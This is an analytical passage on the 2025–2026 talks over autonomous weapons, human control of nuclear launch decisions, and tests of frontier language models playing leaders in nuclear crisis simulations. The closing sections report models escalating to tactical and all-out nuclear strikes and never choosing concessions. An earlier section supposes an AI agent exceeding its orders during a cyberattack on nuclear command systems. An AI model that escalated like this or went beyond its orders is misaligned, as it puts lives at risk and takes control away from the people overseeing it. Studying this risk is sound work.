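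The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The experts' December draft instead uses "context-appropriate", which makes the degree of control depend on the situation. In September 2026, the chair and Türkiye described the final standard as "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcripts. If that is the exact wording, "human" describes the judgment but not necessarily the control, and a state could claim that a software limit provides some of the control.

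Some delegations argued for keeping the two words together. One said, in another United Nations transcript, that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. This is reasonable, but human control alone doesn't guarantee that a court can tell who is responsible. An officer may have the power to stop a swarm and still say that she had no reason to think it was about to attack a farm. A written record of what she approved and what she knew at the time would be more useful to the court than the word "control".

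### The Review Conference of November 2026

More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text before the conference began, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. They included 66 members of the CCW, just over half of its membership. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW requires consensus.

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument governing autonomous weapons. Anews reports that 163 states backed it. The General Assembly decides by vote, so one state can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters aren't binding and leave room for different views. The Assembly's resolution from the previous year, 80/57, reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, and recognized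 that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the CCW to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews cites a Stop Killer Robots count of more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. That count isn't directly comparable to the 163 votes in New York, which were not all votes for a treaty, since an "instrument" may be voluntary. Dozens of UN members also don't belong to the CCW.

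The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings earlier in the week. The members reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

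The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. They must also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2021 conference, because the group now has an agreed starting text and a mandate to produce an instrument. But NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions, and any member can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

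Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could write stricter rules and finish sooner, but the main military powers might stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither of those earlier treaties. A treaty without these powers could still bind many buyers of autonomous weapons and make other countries reluctant to use such weapons, but it wouldn't restrain the states likely to have the most advanced ones.

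### Existing law or new law

Russia gave the clearest defense of existing law at the September preparatory meeting. It said the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. An army could then count almost any procedure as human control, including an order given hours before the attack.

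The United States also relies mainly on existing law and opposes an immediate mandate for a treaty, partly because it expects autonomy to make some attacks more accurate. US domestic rules are more detailed than anything Russia has proposed for other states. Israel has also argued in past expert sessions that existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that views were sharply divided at the experts' March session, where several states wanted binding language on human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life.

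Austria replies that, without common rules, every country will interpret the law in its own way. The disagreement between the ICRC and Sari about verifying targets before launch supports this, since both are interpreting the same duty. A new treaty could settle such questions, but only if the members agreed on more specific wording than "context-appropriate". Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether an army was complying.

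China supports a ban in principle but defines the weapons it would cover very narrowly. Human Rights Watch lists China among the supporters of new law in 2021, but notes that it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, which would leave states free to develop them. In working papers from 2018 and 2022, China described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, can't be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China remains rhetorically committed to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation.

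The United Kingdom requires "context-appropriate human involvement" and presents this as a way to achieve meaningful human control. It considers it unacceptable for a weapon to select and attack targets without such involvement. But the involvement doesn't have to happen at the moment of attack, so the policy can permit authorization in advance. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticizes the UK for not joining the 42 states that declared the experts' draft ready for negotiation in 2025. In September 2026 the UK welcomed the adopted report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support. No change to the British requirement appears to have become public in 2026.

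NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They don't specify who must approve a strike, and members can still disagree about a treaty. For example, Belgium co-sponsored the seven-state proposal, while the United States opposed it.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners would ban

The ICRC supported negotiations on the experts' text but wanted to add two rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Earlier drafts contained a version of the second rule, but it had been dropped by July 2026.

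The two rules depend on each other. Suppose a drone attacks soldiers crossing a field on motorcycles. Its manufacturer could argue that the drone complies with the first rule because it recognizes motorcycles and not people. The second rule would still forbid the attack, because a motorcycle is not military by nature. Both rules would allow a drone to attack a tank, even though the attack would probably kill the crew. The ICRC's proposal limits what may trigger a weapon, so it doesn't protect every person the weapon might kill.

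Its main reason for the first rule is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic battles in which an autonomous weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police might use these weapons, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. Those dangers remain even if a well-trained army could use the weapon lawfully in an empty desert.

A military planner can object that soldiers on foot are lawful targets, and that an army without such drones may shell the whole wood instead. The objection is serious where the drone is accurate and no civilians are present. But someone with a rifle isn't necessarily a combatant, and a wounded soldier may still be holding one. Stop Killer Robots, whose position is close to the ICRC's, would prohibit systems that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the others.

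### Two cases under each position

The practical differences are clearest in two cases. In the first, a warship's gun automatically shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea while the crew watches. In the second, a commander sends fifty drones into a wood for six hours to attack anyone carrying a rifle. The drones select their own targets, and an operator can recall them while the radio link works.

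| Position | Ship's missile defense | Swarm against people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Allowed, within limits | Probably not, because the draft restricts use to military objects |
| ICRC | Allowed, within limits | Prohibited |
| Stop Killer Robots | Allowed, with restrictions | Prohibited |
| United States | Allowed | Allowed if lawful and human judgment is appropriate |
| Russia | Allowed | Allowed if lawful, with control of a kind that Russia chooses |
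| Israel | Allowed under existing law | Allowed if it complies with existing law |
| China | Allowed | Outside China's proposed ban, because an operator can recall the drones |
| United Kingdom | Allowed with suitable human involvement | Depends on whether advance approval is suitable involvement |
| NATO's principles | Allowed | No definite answer |

Nobody in the table would forbid the ship's gun, which suggests that a treaty could exempt such defenses without much controversy. They disagree about the swarm, and the December draft's answer is less firm than it appears in the table, because the draft only recommended the restriction to military objects. In September 2025, Article 36 thought the lack of an explicit ban on antipersonnel systems was unlikely to be resolved soon. A state that accepted the elements without such a ban could argue that the swarm is lawful if its commander can anticipate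 and limit the effects. That would be difficult to prove, because anyone might walk into the wood during the six-hour search.

The American, Russian and Israeli positions allow autonomous weapons if their use is lawful. This condition rules out some uses, since attacking civilians is a crime whatever weapon is used, and a commander may not attack people who have surrendered. But a lawyer has to judge each operation, often with secret evidence. Under the ICRC's rule, a weapon is illegal if its target profile is a person. That is easier to apply, though it would also forbid some attacks that might have been lawful.

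### Rules on learning and predictability

None of these positions distinguishes weapons by how advanced their AI is. When the chair referred to what a weapon "is capable of", he meant whether it can select and engage targets, which an old radar-hunting drone can do without a frontier model. A frontier model that only drafts a target list for an officer falls outside the definition, because a human still intervenes before the attack.

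China's fifth feature comes closest, since it concerns a machine that learns to do more than people expected. The December draft's rule against changing mission parameters through learning has a similar aim. But both cover only changes after activation, and a frontier model whose developers have frozen its internal settings doesn't learn in that sense during a mission, even if it can work out a new way around its orders.

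The ban on unpredictable effects could restrict frontier models more, because their developers can't reliably predict what they will do. But it applies equally to a small image program that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar terrain. A state could also satisfy the ban by limiting the weapon's surroundings without making the model more predictable. For example, an army might put a frontier model in control of a gun on an empty firing range and argue that the gun can hit only the targets there. That argument covers the gun's effects, but not what the model might do through a network connection.

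## Nuclear weapons and the human launch decision

Governments have argued about autonomous drones for more than a decade, but they agree more readily that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said so in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises cover only the final decision. The leader who makes that decision relies on satellites, radars, analysts and planners, and AI can influence all of them.

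### What the pledges cover

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" matters because it extends human control to the warnings and assessments that lead to a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, points out that the 2022 paper doesn't mention AI. An early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained language similar to the pledge, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

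In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's summary added "instead of AI". This understanding covers less than the 2022 pledge because it concerns only the decision, so a government could automate everything from the satellite to the recommendation the leader receives and still comply.

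Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It sets no procedure or penalty. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 bill is firmer. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports.

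| Text | The decision to launch | The information behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions | Political pledge |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | Human control | Not covered | Political pledge |
| US defense act, fiscal 2025 | People must act to carry it out | Not specifically covered | Statement of policy |
| Senate committee bill, 2026 | No AI | Not covered | Binding if enacted |

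All four are function lines.

### The 2026 talks and Russia's position

The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi produced broader but vaguer language. China's official summary of their September meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control" (War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026)). After they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

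A nuclear launch is surely a major military action. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither leader appears to have publicly repeated the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

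Russia has promised less. Jensen and colleagues include it among their seven states, and its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Russia did not join the 2022 paper on human control, though it joined the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), in which five nuclear powers affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

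Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that sentence in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no pledge about AI in their declaration. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* had relayed a report that the three governments were seeking such a pledge. It also claims that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru is unreliable, so both claims need confirmation.

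### From the order to the detonation

In every known nuclear force, a leader's order passes through a chain of people, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. Those people must carry out a genuine order and prevent any launch without one.

In the United States, the president proves his identity to a military command center with a code from a card. The center then sends a coded order to the forces. In an underground launch center for land-based missiles, two officers compare the order with codes from a locked safe. They must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all. Normally a crew in another launch center must do the same before a missile launches.

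The weapons have their own barriers. A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, and many versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Other devices keep a warhead from arming until they sense the forces of a real flight. The warheads on American submarine missiles have no code locks, but since the late 1990s submarine crews have needed a code from outside the submarine to open a safe that holds a launch key.

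These locks work only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Together these layers make it very hard for an outsider, human or machine, to launch a weapon with a forged order. They wouldn't stop an unwise but genuine order, such as one the president gave because an AI system had misled him, since every code would still match. Carrying out a launch takes many people, but an American president needs nobody's agreement to order one, and the officers who turn the switches don't know enough about the crisis to judge his decision. The separation proposal would require several approvals for that decision.

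### What a ban on AI launch leaves open

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry launch orders. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions would still permit AI in most of these systems, and some uses are harmless or helpful. For example, if a program predicts when a missile part will fail, engineers have time to check the prediction.

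Early warning is more dangerous, because a leader may have only minutes to respond before incoming missiles destroy his own. AI might help him by resolving conflicting sensor readings more quickly. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would be like the officer who sees only a cropped picture of the rocket truck and a score.

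AI could also be used in nuclear planning and targeting. Software can already help choose flight paths for a cruise missile, and a model could draft the options that officers present to a president. If the model left out the option to wait, it would influence the president's decision. Senator Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee didn't adopt that ban.

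Keeping the nuclear launch decision with humans leaves another gap, because AI could help attack a country's nuclear forces in a conventional war without having any role in that decision. Suppose American forces use Maven to hunt missile trucks. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a list of conventional targets could include part of China's nuclear force. An American officer might approve the strike as routine, while Chinese leaders see it as an attempt to disarm them. The same could happen if an AI system had authority to attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

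Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they are told. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports for a conventional operation, and another office might later copy the summary into a nuclear assessment. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would help a leader know when to ask for a second source, but only if each office passes it on.

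An AI agent could also start a crisis by exceeding its orders during a cyber operation and entering a rival's NC3 system. The rival would have little time to work out whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals to prevent this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from attacking those systems autonomously, and wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of meaningful human control.

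Either rule would be hard to verify. A government can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos, but not to check what code the rival's computers are running. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A government can still keep unreliable models out of its own warning systems, whatever its rival does.

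It is unclear how much these systems already use AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that China and the United States were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times.

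### The false alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in the warning center near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

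Petrov had the same screen as everyone else in the room, but he also had knowledge that the satellites didn't supply. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that engineers had rushed the system into service. His reasoning about the number of missiles fits a simple formula:

odds of attack after the signal = odds before × (chance of this signal in an attack ÷ chance of this signal in a fault).

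Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm in a tense year has odds of 1 to 10 of being real. If one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while half of all faults would show only a few, then an alarm showing five missiles lowers the odds to 0.1 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.002, or 1 to 500. Petrov later said he had thought the chances were about even.

He couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But he did keep a false alarm from reaching them as a confirmed attack during one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

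A modern AI model could probably also reason, as Petrov did, that no one would start a nuclear war with five missiles. But that rule would have given the wrong answer in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and the screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake by checking with the warning stations, which had detected nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies exactly the data that an attack would. The officers' advantage was a separate source, which a human with only the computer's output would also have lacked.

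### Approval given before the war

If only the president can order a nuclear launch, an enemy that could prevent retaliation by destroying Washington has a reason to strike there first. President Eisenhower dealt with this through pre-authorization. In 1957 he approved the use of nuclear weapons by certain senior commanders if an attack left no time to reach the president, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. Britain has a similar arrangement today, in which each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

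The deterrence argument for delegating launch authority is that retaliation no longer depends on one person's survival. The objection is that more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1961, Kennedy's advisers warned him that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. If each of *n* commanders has a yearly chance *p* of misusing the authority, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten commanders and *p* = 0.1 percent, that is about 1 percent a year. Requiring two people to agree to a launch lowers this risk.

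The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman, an American journalist, describes it in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Three conditions had to hold:

1. Soviet leaders had switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system had lost contact with the leadership.

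A small crew in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on duty.

The crew would have been a weak check. Their leaders had already given permission, their information came from the system's sensors, and they would have had nobody left to ask. They could still have refused, but they would have had to do so believing that an enemy had just destroyed their country.

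Perimeter could deter an American attack on Moscow only if the Americans knew about it, but the Soviet government kept it secret. It could also make Soviet leaders more patient. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. His argument applies even if the system is secret. However, if the sensors and communications failed during a crisis, the failure could look like the conditions for launch.

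The system's logic doesn't depend on AI, but some Americans have proposed an AI version. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses, because new weapons leave a president too little time to respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But reduced human control would also make it harder to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. Submarines that can survive a first strike offer much of the same deterrence and give people time to check what happened.

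### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behaved when playing national leaders. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries and chose actions over 14 turns. All five models escalated to some degree, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Those models are now several generations old.

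Payne, who teaches at King's College London, used newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises between two fictional nuclear powers, over a total of 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

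In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning it made limited strikes on the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

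No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The rules account for part of these results. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The models could see the territorial balance, so they had a reason to escalate, and no real population suffered. Payne also included random accidents that could turn a nuclear action into a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from such accidents, and Gemini chose the only deliberate one. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No humans played for comparison, and they might also use more nuclear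 weapons in a game scored this way than they would in real life.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 76 escalation scenarios with five possible answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied which country the model advised and asked each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

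Some of the gap comes from counting games rather than single decisions. If turns were independent, a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). GPT-5.2's figure in Payne's games was 64 percent, so the scoring, the deadlines and the opponent's moves probably matter too. Neither experiment can predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. Multiple-choice questions leave out options such as asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either.

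For a government, the more useful finding is that the answers were unstable. Answers matched across all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

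A president who receives one confident recommendation can't see this variation. His staff could ask the model the same question many times, change the wording, and show him how often the answer changed. In a crisis with ten minutes to decide, they might have time to run the model again but not to find out which answer was right.
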